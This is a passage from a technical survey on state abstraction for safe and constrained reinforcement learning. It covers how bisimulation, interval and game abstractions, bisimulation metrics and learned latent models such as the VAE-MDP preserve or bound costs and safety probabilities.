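Bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL formulas. Segala and Lynch proved this classical result for systems with both probabilistic and nondeterministic choices, building on a definition by Larsen and Skou, and Baier and Katoen cover it in their textbook on model checking. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2011) restate the result in *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* and add that it also holds for PCTL*, a larger logic that allows arbitrary combinations of conditions on one path.

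For reachability, the earlier induction for costs carries over. Let p_n(s) be the highest probability with which any policy reaches an unsafe state from s within n steps, which is 1 if s is itself unsafe. For any other state s, with p_n(B) as the value that all states in block B share,

p_{n+1}(s) = max_a Σ_B P(B|s,a) · p_n(B)

Merged states have the same right-hand side, so they also have the same highest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest probability, and replacing it with an average over π(a|B) gives the probability under a given block policy π. For the probability of staying safe until reaching the goal, the value is 1 in goal states and 0 in unsafe states, and the same formula applies in all other states.

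#### Why a coarser relation is not enough

States can satisfy the same PCTL formulas without being bisimilar. Song and colleagues give an example with two states, s and r, that lead to three absorbing states.

| Option | Destination 1 | Destination 2 | Destination 3 | Available in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | s and r |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | s and r |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | r only |

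For any set of destinations, the third option's probability lies between those of the other two. Adding it therefore doesn't change the highest or lowest probability, and s and r satisfy the same formulas. But bisimulation does not merge s and r, because no random mix of the first two options reproduces the third. Song and colleagues define coarser relations that match PCTL and PCTL* exactly. These relations would merge the two states, which allows smaller models.

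Merging s and r causes errors in a constrained problem, because the best achievable result can differ between them. Suppose destination 1 is the goal, destination 2 is unsafe, and the probability of reaching destination 2 must be at most 0.3. From s, only the first option meets this limit, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.3. From r, the third option also meets it and reaches the goal with probability 0.4. The constrained optimum depends on which pairs of probabilities a single policy can achieve, but each limit in a PCTL formula concerns only one event. Ordinary bisimulation preserves these pairs because it preserves whole distributions over blocks.

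The coarser relations can also fail to preserve probabilities when another process runs alongside. Song and colleagues combine s and r with the same third process and find an event whose probability can reach 0.36 with r but never exceeds 0.34 with s. Bisimilar states remain bisimilar in such combinations, so an engineer can simplify the model of one machine before modelling the whole factory.

### Turning a probability into a cost

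A designer who already has a CMDP solver can write reachability as a cost. In the modified problem, any action in an unsafe state has cost 1 and leads to an absorbing end state, and all other actions have cost 0. The total cost of a run is then 1 if it reaches an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, so V_C without discounting is exactly the probability of reaching one. Cost-model irrelevance on this modified problem preserves that probability for every block policy, because the cost now marks the unsafe states in place of the label.

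Ending the run at the first unsafe state keeps V_C from counting repeated visits. Leaving out the discount also matters, because discounting makes harm look less likely than it is. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 50 adds only 0.61 to the cost, so a policy that always collides at that step would seem to satisfy a limit of 0.7.

*Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026) relies on a similar condition for models with a fixed policy. Path abstraction removes intermediate states and replaces the routes through them with direct transitions. If no transitions lead out of the goal states, the probabilities of the direct transitions add up to the exact probability of reaching a goal, and the method also preserves the expected reward.

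Absorbing states remove any reward the agent would have earned after a violation. If a robot keeps working after a scratch, the modified problem understates the return of risky policies. The designer can avoid this by using the single bit described earlier, which records whether a violation has already happened, so that only the first violation has a cost.

### When the state needs a counter

A requirement such as "at most three violations" needs more than one bit. Suppose a robot passes ten people in each run and can't tell the encounters apart. Passing fast earns a reward of 1 and counts as a violation, while passing slowly earns 0.8. With a limit of 3 on the expected number of violations, the robot can drive fast with probability 0.3 each time, for a return of 8.6, but it commits more than three violations in about 35% of runs. With a counter in the state, it can drive fast past the first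 three people and slowly past the rest, which also gives a return of 8.6 but never leads to a fourth violation.

Whether the counter has to come before the abstraction depends on what the abstraction preserves. If the label v marks each violation, label-preserving bisimulation preserves the probability of four or more of them without any counter. PCTL* can express the event directly:

◊(v ∧ X◊(v ∧ X◊(v ∧ X◊v)))

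A planner still needs the count to act on it, but it can attach the counter to the blocks afterwards. Either all states in a block are violations or none are, so the abstract model updates the count correctly.

This fails for an abstraction built on expected costs. If M and N share a block, no single rule for updating a counter of shattered glass is correct for both, because pushing never increases the count in M but increases it a tenth of the time in N. The designer must therefore add the counter to the state before abstracting. If the fourth violation is then given a cost of 1 and the others a cost of 0, cost-model irrelevance separates M from N wherever the difference between them can still affect that cost.

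Counting first can also give a smaller model. After four violations, the requirement can no longer be met, so all later states can share a block as far as safety is concerned. The counter needs only five values (0 to 3, and "more than 3"), so it multiplies the number of states by at most five. A running total of finely graded costs needs more values, such as 32 for steps of 0.1 and a limit of 3.

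### Relations that ignore the number of steps

Label-preserving bisimulation distinguishes a state one step from a hazard and a state five steps away, even if nothing relevant happens on the longer route. Stutter bisimulation can merge the two, because it lets several steps match a single one as long as the labels don't change. It preserves unbounded requirements such as ◊unsafe and ¬unsafe U goal, but not the next and bounded-until operators, since the merged states differ in whether the hazard can be reached within three steps. According to *Distribution-based Bisimulation and Bisimulation Metric in Probabilistic Automata* (2015), the closely related weak bisimulation also preserves the part of PCTL without "next".

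This kind of merge doesn't preserve discounted costs either. At γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 is discounted to 0.9 after one step and to about 0.59 after five.

The relation also has to distinguish states where the agent can wait forever from states where it can't. A robot that can stop in front of a hazard can keep its probability of harm at 0, but a robot on a conveyor belt that carries it into the hazard can't, even though the labels along both routes are the same until the harm occurs.

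A logic that doesn't count steps suits models in which one abstract action covers many ground steps. El Mqirmi and colleagues plan with options, which are courses of action that run until some condition ends them, and concentrate on the part of PCTL without "next" and bounded until. That part can express all their limits on capture and requirements for reaching the goal.

#### Weak relations with costs

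Turrini and Hermanns add costs to weak bisimulation in *Cost Preserving Bisimulations for Probabilistic Automata*. Their cost-preserving version lets a sequence of internal steps, which an outside observer can't see, match a single step if the expected total cost is the same.

They illustrate this with a wireless relay that repeats each transmission until it succeeds. If an attempt costs 25 and succeeds three times in four, the expected cost of one hop is 25/0.75, or about 33.3. The relation can treat this hop as equivalent to a single reliable transmission that always costs 33.3. But in one run out of sixteen, the real relay needs at least three attempts, which cost at least 75. The relation therefore preserves an expected-cost budget but not the probability of a large cost, as in the glass wall example.

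Their cost-bounding version requires only that one system cost no more than the other. Comparing costs step by step is too strict, because it can reject a system that is cheaper overall. In one of their examples, the first system takes three internal steps at a cost of 5 each and then a visible step at a cost of 2, for a total of 17. The second takes four internal steps at 3 each and then the same visible step at 2, for a total of 14. If the first three internal steps of each system are matched, the second system's remaining steps cost 3 + 2 = 5, while the first system's remaining step costs 2. Turrini and Hermanns therefore compare the total cost of reaching the next point where the visible behaviour can change.

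A budget guarantee needs an upper bound on the cost, so the abstract model must be the one with the higher cost. In the wireless example, a relay with two long hops costs 38 per message and one with three short hops costs 26, because the energy per attempt grows with the square of the distance. If the two-hop model stays within budget, so does the three-hop relay, but the reverse does not follow. Turrini and Hermanns also give algorithms that check their relations in polynomial time.

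### Bounds instead of exact probabilities

Sometimes even the weaker relations leave too many blocks. A coarser abstraction can still support a guarantee if it gives a range that contains the true probability.

Simulation is the one-sided version of bisimulation. The abstract state must match everything the ground state can do, but it may also do more. If no policy in the abstract model reaches an unsafe state with a probability above 0.1, then no policy in the ground problem does. If some abstract policy does exceed 0.1, the ground problem may still be safe, because that policy may rely on behaviour that only the abstract model allows.

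This works for requirements that cover all policies, but a planner looking for one good policy faces a different problem. Suppose K and W share a block, so that driving fast may or may not mean passing a person. If the planner could choose between these outcomes, it would always choose the harmless one and rate driving fast as free of risk. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker avoid this in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* by turning the abstract model into a two-player game. The agent chooses its actions, and a second player makes the choices that merging created. The result is the worst case if the second player works against the agent and the best case if it cooperates.

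*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with two others. In its example, states q and r share a block, and an action leads to a particular state with probability 0.1 from q and 0 from r. If that state is unsafe, averaging with equal weights gives a risk of 0.05, half the true risk at q. An interval MDP, which stores a range for each transition probability, records [0, 0.1]. In the game, the opponent picks q or r, and then the agent acts.

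Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging gives no guarantee for an arbitrary partition, since the abstract probability can be too high or too low. The interval model and the game both give best-case and worst-case values that always bound the true optimal probability. They trace the averaging method to Simão and colleagues, whose safety guarantee is unaffected because it assumes cost-model irrelevance, under which all states in a block agree on the averaged quantities.

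In the merged corridor, the interval for the probability of harm when driving fast is [0, 1]. A robot that plans for the worst case with a limit of 0.1 therefore drives fast a tenth of the time in both corridors. Its true probability of harm is 0.05 and its return is 0.82, the same as when the planner put all the weight on W. The game's worst-case bound is at least as tight, because the agent acts after the opponent has picked the ground state. The game's policy may therefore differ between K and W, so the robot must be able to tell them apart to run it. If its sensors don't distinguish them, it can use only the interval policy.

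#### Which way a bound must err

A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on the probability of harm under the policy that will run. If the model underestimates this probability even slightly, it can lead us to certify a policy that breaks the limit. A guarantee about reaching the goal instead needs a lower bound on the probability of reaching it. A lower bound on the probability of harm can show that the safety requirement is impossible to meet, which is the case if the bound exceeds the limit for every policy.

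El Mqirmi and colleagues build two models. The "safe" model uses the highest chance of reaching a bad state, and they check safety constraints there. The "optimal" model uses the lowest, and they use it to judge how well a policy could perform. The camera between Hall A and Room A detects an agent with probability 0.18 if the agent is in direct view and 0.06 if the agent stays hidden. For the camera between Hall B and Room B, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.05. If detections are independent, a route that passes each camera once has a capture probability of 1 − 0.82 × 0.85 ≈ 0.30 in the safe model and 1 − 0.94 × 0.95 ≈ 0.11 in the optimal one. The capture probability is below the limit of 0.15 only in the optimal model, and this doesn't show that the route is safe, because an agent that is still learning may walk in full view.

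Requirements that contain negations or nested probabilities need both upper and lower bounds, because negating a statement reverses which bound is safe to use. In *Abstraction Framework for Markov Decision Processes and PCTL via Games*, Kattenbelt and Huth develop game abstractions for arbitrary PCTL formulas.

#### When the bounds are too wide

A valid bound may still be too loose to show whether a system is safe. In an example from *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011), a coarse abstraction places the highest probability of reaching a target between 0.01 and 1, and the lowest between 0 and 1. A more precise abstraction fixes the highest at exactly 0.01 and puts the lowest between 0 and 0.01. If the safety limit is 0.05, the first abstraction cannot show whether any policy is safe, while the second proves that every policy is. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework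 for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) combines the game with a procedure that refines the abstraction, so a designer can start with few blocks and split them where necessary.

The same problem arises when a designer divides a continuous space into finitely many cells. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) explains that computing the error separately and adding it to the final answer gives conservative guarantees, while storing it in the transition intervals gives more accurate ones. Its method adds a second layer of intervals and obtains even tighter bounds. Interval models can also become too large. *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs* (Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál, 2014) shows how to merge their states while preserving PCTL properties.

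To choose the partition, Schmidt and colleagues look for small sets of conditions on the state variables, such as "battery at least 1", that guarantee a high or low probability of harm, and they group states that satisfy the same conditions. In their experiments, the game-based models performed best, and many abstractions were much smaller than the original model but still gave near-optimal policies. The method currently has to solve the full model before abstracting it, which removes most of the benefit for a single problem. To avoid this, they find the conditions in a small version of the problem and reuse them in a larger one. Their electric taxi model has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about 8,200 on a 10 × 10 grid, and they report that conditions found in small models often carry over to larger ones.

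## How far can an approximate abstraction misstate a cost or a safety probability?

States in a real problem are rarely identical, so a useful abstraction has to merge states that differ a little. Interval models record those differences as ranges. A simpler approach is to average the merged states into an ordinary model and calculate how wrong its answers can be. But small differences build up over a long run, so the margin of error can be larger than the budget itself.

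### The error in a known model

Suppose costs lie between 0 and C_max, and the abstract model gives each action an immediate cost within ε_C of the true cost in every state of the block. Suppose also that its probabilities of moving to each block are within ε_P of the true ones in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. Both conditions hold for every choice of weights if every two merged states differ by at most ε_C in cost and ε_P in these probabilities, because an average can't be further from a state than the most distant state in the average.

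Take a block policy, and let D be the largest gap between a ground state's true cost value V_C(s) and the value V̂_C that the model gives for its block. For a state s in block A,

V_C(s) − V̂_C(A) = Σ_a π(a|A) · [ C(s,a) − C(A,a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · (V_C(s′) − V̂_C(φ(s′))) + γ · Σ_B (P(B|s,a) − P(B|A,a)) · V̂_C(B) ]

The difference in immediate cost is at most ε_C. The sum over next states s′ adds at most γD, since no state has a gap larger than D. The sum over blocks adds at most γ · ε_P · C_max/(1−γ), because the model's cost values lie between 0 and C_max/(1−γ), and moving a share ε_P of the probability changes their average by at most ε_P times that range. Solving for D gives

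D ≤ (ε_C + γ · ε_P · C_max/(1−γ)) / (1−γ)

With γ = 0.99, ε_C = 0.01, ε_P = 0.001 and C_max = 1, the bound is 10.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. The cost error contributes 1.0 and the transition error contributes 9.9, even though ε_P is a tenth of ε_C, because at this discount a unit of transition error adds 99 times as much to the bound as a unit of cost error. With γ = 0.9, the same errors give a bound of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 10, or 1.9% of the range compared with 10.9%.

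The actual error can come close to this bound. Suppose a robot patrols corridors with loose tiles. At each step, a wheel jams with probability 0.001, and the robot then permanently blocks a fire exit, at a cost of 1 per step. Until then, each step costs 0.01. The model merges these corridors with sound ones, which have no cost or risk, and puts all the weight on the sound ones, so its cost value is 0. The true value is 0.109/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 9.9.

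#### What the margin does to a budget

A budget of 10 at γ = 0.99 allows an average cost of 0.1 per step. A policy with a modelled cost of 10 could have a true cost of 20.9. To guarantee a budget b, the planner has to keep the modelled cost at or below b − 10.9. This is impossible for b = 10, because even a policy with zero modelled cost could have a true cost of 10.9. For b = 25, the limit on modelled cost is 14.1.

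Holding back part of the budget lowers the return, but by a limited amount. Let e_C be the bound D for cost and e_R the same bound for reward. As in the proof for reward-and-cost bisimulation, we can average any ground policy over the blocks. If the model's weights match that policy's visits, the averaged policy has the same return and cost in the model. Switching to the planner's weights changes the return by at most e_R and the cost by at most e_C. So the planner may choose the averaged version of any ground policy with a cost of at most b − 2e_C. The planner's policy therefore earns at least the constrained optimum for a budget of b − 2e_C, minus 2e_R. With a budget of 25 and e_C = 10.9, that is the optimum for a budget of only 3.2.

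For a budget of 0, the margin rules out every policy. The designer then needs a model that can only overestimate costs.

#### Harm that can happen only once

The bound is much smaller for a safety probability. If the cost is 1 on first reaching an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, the total cost can't exceed 1, so 1 replaces C_max/(1−γ) in the derivation. If merged states have the same safety labels, ε_C is 0. The error in the discounted probability of harm is then at most γε_P/(1−γ), or 0.099 with the numbers above. Without a discount, the error over n steps is at most n · ε_P, or 0.1 for 100 steps.

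No such bound exists without a discount or a limit on the number of steps. The robot on loose tiles eventually jams with probability 1, but the model gives that probability as 0.

### Tolerances on reward

The best-known results on approximate abstraction concern only reward. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) defines four classes of abstraction with a tolerance ε. Approximate Q\*-irrelevance merges states whose optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. Approximate model-irrelevance merges states if, for every action, their rewards differ by at most ε and so do their probabilities of moving to each block of merged states. Of the other two classes, one compares Q-values after dividing each by the sum over actions, and the other does the same with the exponentials of the Q-values. These two classes can merge states whose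 values have similar proportions but different sizes, though the loss bounds also assume that the sums are close.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the abstract model's best policy loses at most this much return in the ground problem:

- Approximate Q\*-irrelevance: 2ε/(1−γ)²
- Approximate model-irrelevance: 2ε · (1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1−γ)³, where |S| is the number of ground states

At γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, so a bound of 100 on the loss is uninformative. The bound for Q\*-irrelevance reaches 100 at ε = 0.005, and the bound for model-irrelevance with 1,000 ground states reaches it at about ε = 0.00000005. The number of states matters because the tolerance applies to each block separately, so many small errors can add up. A tolerance on total variation would limit their sum. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) cites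 a tighter model-irrelevance bound that counts blocks instead of ground states and has (1−γ)² in the denominator. With 100 blocks, it stays informative up to about ε = 0.00005.

Actual losses can be far below these limits. Abel and colleagues tested approximate Q\*-irrelevance at γ = 0.95, where the largest possible return is 20. In a taxi problem, tolerances between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without reducing the return, although the bound allowed a loss of 16 to 20. Larger tolerances sharply reduced the return. Abel and colleagues attribute this to the taxi having a goal, because it earns nothing once the abstraction hides something it needs to reach that goal.

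None of the four bounds limits a cost. Even at ε = 0, all four classes merge K (the clear corridor) with W (the corridor with a person in it). The bounds guarantee no loss of return in this case, but the costs of driving fast in the two states differ by 1, the largest difference possible.

A tolerance can hide a hazard even when the hazard affects the reward. In Abel and colleagues' Minefield problem, most moves earn 0.2, moving up in the top row earns 1, and stepping on a mine earns nothing. They use a 10 × 4 grid with five mines and a tolerance of 0.5. A loss of 0.2 is within that tolerance, so the condition may allow a state beside a mine to share a block with one that isn't. The return stayed close to optimal as the tolerance grew. But the experiment measured only the number of abstract states and the return, so we don't know how often the agent stepped on a mine.

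A designer can replace reward with cost in approximate model-irrelevance, and the bound on D then applies if the transition error is measured in total variation. The same substitution doesn't work in Q\*-irrelevance, which would then compare states by their lowest achievable cost. The doors in front of K and W both have a lowest cost of 0, since the robot can always drive slowly, so they may share a block. But under a policy that drives fast, one door leads to a cost of 0 and the other to a cost of 1.

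### A distance between states

Total variation can also be too strict. If one action heats a motor to exactly 80.0 degrees and another heats it to exactly 80.1, the total variation between the outcomes is 1, as large as if the second action had destroyed the motor. The bisimulation metric of Ferns, Panangaden and Precup instead takes into account how differently the two outcomes behave. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, give it in a version for a single policy π:

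d_R(s₁,s₂) = (1−γ) · |R_π(s₁) − R_π(s₂)| + γ · W(P_π(·|s₁), P_π(·|s₂))

R_π and P_π are the expected reward and the next-state probabilities under π. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. W uses d_R to measure the distance between states, so d_R appears on both sides of the equation. To solve it, one can start with a distance of 0 between all states and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to a unique fixed point. The distance between two states is 0 exactly when they are bisimilar on reward under π. To compare states across all actions instead of under one policy, one can take the maximum of the right-hand side over actions.

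The metric limits the difference in value:

|V_R(s₁) − V_R(s₂)| ≤ d_R(s₁,s₂)/(1−γ)

The proof is again by induction on the number of steps. If the inequality holds for the value of the first n steps, moving probability an average distance w changes the expected n-step value by at most w/(1−γ). Adding the difference in immediate reward gives the inequality for n + 1 steps.

Nothing in the argument depends on R being a reward, so a cost metric has the same form:

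d_C(s₁,s₂) = (1−γ) · |C_π(s₁) − C_π(s₂)| + γ · W(P_π(·|s₁), P_π(·|s₂))
|V_C(s₁) − V_C(s₂)| ≤ d_C(s₁,s₂)/(1−γ)

Here d_C measures the distances inside W. Under a policy that always drives fast, with γ = 0.99, the reward distance between K and W is 0 and the cost distance is 0.01. Dividing the cost distance by 1 − γ gives 1, the exact difference in cost value. The cost distance between the doors is 0.0099, so the metric also separates states that lead to the harm.

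Under a policy that always drives slowly, however, the cost distance between K and W is 0. If a designer merges states using a metric computed for a cautious policy, the resulting model may misstate the costs of a faster one. Taking the maximum over actions avoids this, because the distance then includes the effect of "fast" whether or not the current policy chooses it.

### Guarantees for a learned model

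The methods so far require knowing the true costs and probabilities. Delgrange and colleagues start instead with a policy trained by ordinary deep reinforcement learning in an unknown, continuous environment. They run the policy, record what happens, and use the data to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The encoder turns each state into a short string of bits. A latent model, which they call a VAE-MDP, learns to predict the next string and the reward, and a new latent policy learns to imitate the original. Because the latent model has finitely many states, model-checking software can compute its probability of reaching an unsafe one.

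Unlike *AlwaysSafe*, this method doesn't need a safety model in advance. But it checks a policy after training and doesn't keep the agent safe while it learns. Its guarantees also cover the latent policy but not the original one.

#### One distance for reward and one for labels

Delgrange and colleagues use the reward metric d_R and a second metric, d_L, for safety labels. If two states have different labels, d_L is 1. Otherwise,

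d_L(s₁,s₂) = γ · W(P_π(·|s₁), P_π(·|s₂))

where d_L measures the distances inside W. This distance is 0 exactly when the states satisfy label-preserving bisimulation under the policy π. If driving fast in W leads to a state labelled "collision" with probability 0.1, and otherwise to the same end state as in K, then d_L between K and W is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 for a policy that always drives fast.

Nobody can compute these distances for a large unknown environment, so Delgrange and colleagues bound them with two average prediction errors called local losses, the same two as in *WAE-PCN*. L_R is the average error in the predicted reward. L_P, the transition loss, is the average Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted distributions over latent states, which equals the total variation distance when the latent space is discrete. Both averages weight states by how often the latent policy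 visits them in the real environment.

The bound on return also has the same form as in *WAE-PCN*, so a designer could put a cost in it. For a discounted safety probability, in which harm after t steps counts γ^t, the average error is at most

γ · L_P/(1−γ)

This is the earlier bound for harm that happens once, with the average transition error in place of the largest. The proof averages the errors over the policy's long-run distribution of states. This distribution does not change from one step to the next, so the average error e is the same at the current and next states. Therefore e is at most γe + γL_P, and solving for e gives the bound. The proof requires the long-run distribution to exist, so Delgrange and colleagues assume an ergodic environment. They note that tasks with repeated episodes satisfy this assumption.

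Averaging makes the bound possible to estimate from data, but the bound then no longer holds for every state. Discounting later harm less also weakens the bound. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the weight on harm at step 50 from 0.61 to 0.95, but with L_P = 0.001 it also raises the bound from 0.099 to 0.999.

#### Copying the labels

The bounds assume that a state and its latent always have the same labels. Delgrange and colleagues guarantee this by copying each label into its own bit of the latent, using a labelling function that they assume is known. The encoder fills only the remaining bits, so it can't merge an unsafe state with a safe one.

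This protects labeled states, but not the states that lead to them. If the only label is "collision", K and W have the same labels, and the encoder can merge them, although this raises L_P. Adding the label "person present" prevents the merge, but the designer then needs a reliable way to tell, from each state the robot observes, whether a person is there. With camera images, this could be the hardest part of the problem.

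### States the policy rarely visits

The average loss can be small even when the error in a rare state is large. Suppose one visit in a thousand is to W, and driving fast there always leads to a collision. The encoder merges W with K, the latent model predicts no collision, and every other prediction is exact. Then L_P is only 0.001, but the model gives a collision probability of 0 at W, where the true discounted value is 0.99.

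Delgrange and colleagues do have a bound for individual states. An error at a state s, multiplied by the share of time ξ(s) that the policy spends there, can't exceed the average error. For two states that share a latent, this leads to the same factor as in *WAE-PCN*, and the difference in their discounted safety probabilities is at most

(γ · L_P/(1−γ)) · (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂))

With L_P = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and 1% of visits to each state, this bound is 0.099 × 200 = 19.8, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. It becomes informative only if the policy spends about a fifth of its time in each of the two states. In a continuous environment, a single state usually has probability 0, but the same reasoning works for regions. If a region receives a fraction f of the visits, the average error inside it is at most the overall bound divided by f.

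The starting state has the same problem. If every episode lasts 100 steps and begins in the same state, and the policy never returns to it, that state accounts for 1% of visits. Safety checks usually report the probability of harm from the start of an episode, and the bound on the error in that probability is then 9.9.

A careful policy weakens the guarantee in dangerous situations, where it matters most. The policy rarely visits those situations, so the model's errors there hardly affect the average L_P. If the robot later ends up in one, perhaps because someone has moved the furniture, it has to rely on predictions that could be badly wrong even when L_P is small.

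### Estimating the loss from samples

Estimating L_P directly would take many next states from the same state and action, and an ordinary run provides only one. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound on L_P. At each step, they take 1 minus the probability that the latent model gave to the latent state that actually came next, and they average these numbers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates of this bound and of L_R are within ε of their true values after

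T ≥ ln(4/δ)/(2ε²)

steps. In their experiments, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.005, which takes about 33,400 steps. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, whose standard form assumes independent samples. Successive steps of a run are usually correlated, so one would want more of them or leave gaps between the ones used.

At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the loss becomes an error of 0.99 in the safety bound, which is far too large to certify a probability. Estimating the safety bound to within 0.01 takes about 330 million steps, according to the formula.

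The upper bound has a more basic limitation, because it stays above 0 even for a perfect model. If a fair coin decides between two latent states and the model predicts each with probability 0.5, L_P is 0, but the estimate is 0.5 at every step. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that randomness in the latent model can inflate their estimates. To certify an average error of 0.1 at γ = 0.99, the estimate has to be about 0.001, so the latent model must predict the next latent state almost with certainty. Merging states usually makes a model more random, even if the original environment is deterministic, because the next latent state can depend on which of the merged states the agent is in.

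### What the experiments measured

Delgrange and colleagues tested the VAE-MDP on five standard control tasks, with latent states of 9 to 16 bits. The latent policies eventually matched the returns of the original policies. The estimated reward loss was low, but the estimated transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6 in most runs. At γ = 0.99, these transition losses give bounds of about 20 to 59 on the average error of a probability.

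Training was also fragile because a variational autoencoder can suffer posterior collapse, in which it learns to ignore its latent space. In the cart-and-pole task, an encoder trained on evenly drawn samples ended up using only two latent states. Delgrange and colleagues countered this by adding terms to the objective and sampling more often from rarely used latent states. But that sampling rule sets priorities by counting visits to latent states, so if W already shares a latent state with K, its samples get the same low priority as K's. Their alternative rule, which favours transitions that the model handles badly, could help with a state like W.

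The VAE-MDP's training objective replaces the Wasserstein distance with a different measure, so improving the objective doesn't necessarily improve the guarantee. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) train on the local losses directly in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*. Their WAE-MDP learned up to ten times faster than the VAE-MDP, and its losses were similar or lower when the policies performed similarly.

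The new model also corrects an error in the older model, which predicted each bit independently. Suppose one bit marks the goal and another marks unsafe states, and the agent moves to the goal half of the time and to an unsafe state the other half. Independent predictions then give a probability of one quarter to a state that is both the goal and unsafe, although no such state exists. The new model instead makes each bit's probability depend on the bits before it.

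Delgrange and colleagues then used the latent models to compute how likely each policy was to fail before the end of an episode, with γ = 0.99. The last column below lists the bound on the average error, which is 99 times the estimated transition loss.

| Task | Failure | Latent states | Estimated transition loss | Computed failure value | Bound on average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Unsafe position or angle | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 39.6 |
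| MountainCar | Goal not reached | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | Goal not reached | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | Unsafe position or angle | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | Safe region not reached and held | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53.4 |

The computed failure values are low, but the guarantee doesn't support any of them. Even the smallest error bound is 13, and a failure value can't exceed 1. The values may still be accurate, since the estimated losses include the randomness of the latent models, which may inflate the bounds. Discounting also makes the values hard to interpret. A failure at step 200 counts only 0.13, so a value of 0.032 could mean a 24% chance of failing at that step.

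Delgrange and colleagues also compared the return each policy actually earned with the return computed from the latent model. The differences ranged from 0.04 for LunarLander to 4.3 for Pendulum. Failures can be checked similarly, by running the policy and counting them. The 33,400 steps needed to estimate the losses would make 334 episodes of 100 steps each. If the episodes are independent and none fails, the failure probability is below 1.6% with 99.5% confidence. This result is far stronger than the bound and involves no discounting. With the latent model, though, an engineer can check other properties without new runs and look for the paths that lead to a failure.

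#### Later work

More recent work still does not show that a small loss gives a useful safety guarantee. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) proves that the latent it trains is a bisimulation if the training objective reaches its global optimum and the networks can represent the required predictions exactly. The latent has to capture everything in the history that helps to predict the next latent and the reward. It doesn't have to predict costs, so it could merge K and W even at the global optimum.

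In its review of related work, *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) describes a method that computes safety filters inside a latent world model. The method works well in practice, but how to prove that the latent certificates hold for the real system remains an open question. The paper also cites a result that an exact latent model can hide directions of movement that matter for safety. Zero prediction error is therefore not enough if the model isn't required to predict what matters for safety.

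### Data collected through the abstraction

The VAE-MDP's encoder receives the ground states during training. An agent that observes only blocks while it learns has data that are harder to use. Starre and colleagues show that its samples can depend on one another even though the underlying problem is an ordinary MDP.

In their example, block A contains states 1 and 2, and there is only one action. State 1 leads to block B with probability 0.6 and to block C with probability 0.4, while state 2 leads to B with probability 0.4. The agent always returns from B to state 1 and from C to state 2. If it starts in state 1, its first exit from A leads to B with probability 0.6 and its second with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. If the exits were independent, both would lead to B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The true probability is 0.36, because a first visit to B makes a second more likely.

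If B is a harmful state, the harms come in clusters, so an engineer who treats the samples as independent will be too confident in the estimated harm rate. Starre and colleagues point out that most guarantees for learning a model rely on independent samples.

Their solution is to compare each outcome with its probability in the ground state where the agent really was. These differences average to 0 whatever happened before, which makes them a martingale difference sequence, and Azuma's inequality for such sequences doesn't require independence. With n blocks and N samples of an action in a block, the absolute errors in the estimated probabilities add up to ε or more with probability at most

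2^n · e^(−Nε²/8)

To get the total variation below 0.001 with ten blocks and 95% confidence, the agent needs about 20 million samples of each action in each block, about four times the roughly 5 million it would need if the samples were independent.

Even then, the estimate is accurate only for the mix of ground states the agent visited, and a new policy can change that mix. Starre and colleagues therefore also require merged states to have similar rewards and transition probabilities.

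Under these conditions, they prove that an adapted version of R-MAX, a standard exploration algorithm, comes within a fixed margin of the best return. The main part of the margin is 3g, where

g = T · η_R + (T(T−1)/2) · η_T · n

T is the number of steps the optimal policy needs to get close to its long-run performance, and η_R and η_T are the tolerances for rewards and for the probability of moving to each block. With T = 100, ten blocks, η_R = 0.01 and η_T = 0.001, g is 50.5 and the margin is 151.5, more than the largest possible total reward of 100. The proof also bounds the gap between the true and modelled value of every block policy. Enforcing a cost budget requires this kind of bound, and the proof should also work with costs in place of rewards.

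The exploration itself would still be unsafe. R-MAX assigns the highest possible reward to any action it hasn't tried often enough, and it keeps exploring until it has enough samples of every action in every block. If K and W share a block and the robot meets them equally often, it would drive fast past a person about 10 million times while collecting 20 million samples of "fast".

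## Do learned bisimulation metrics keep what constraints depend on?

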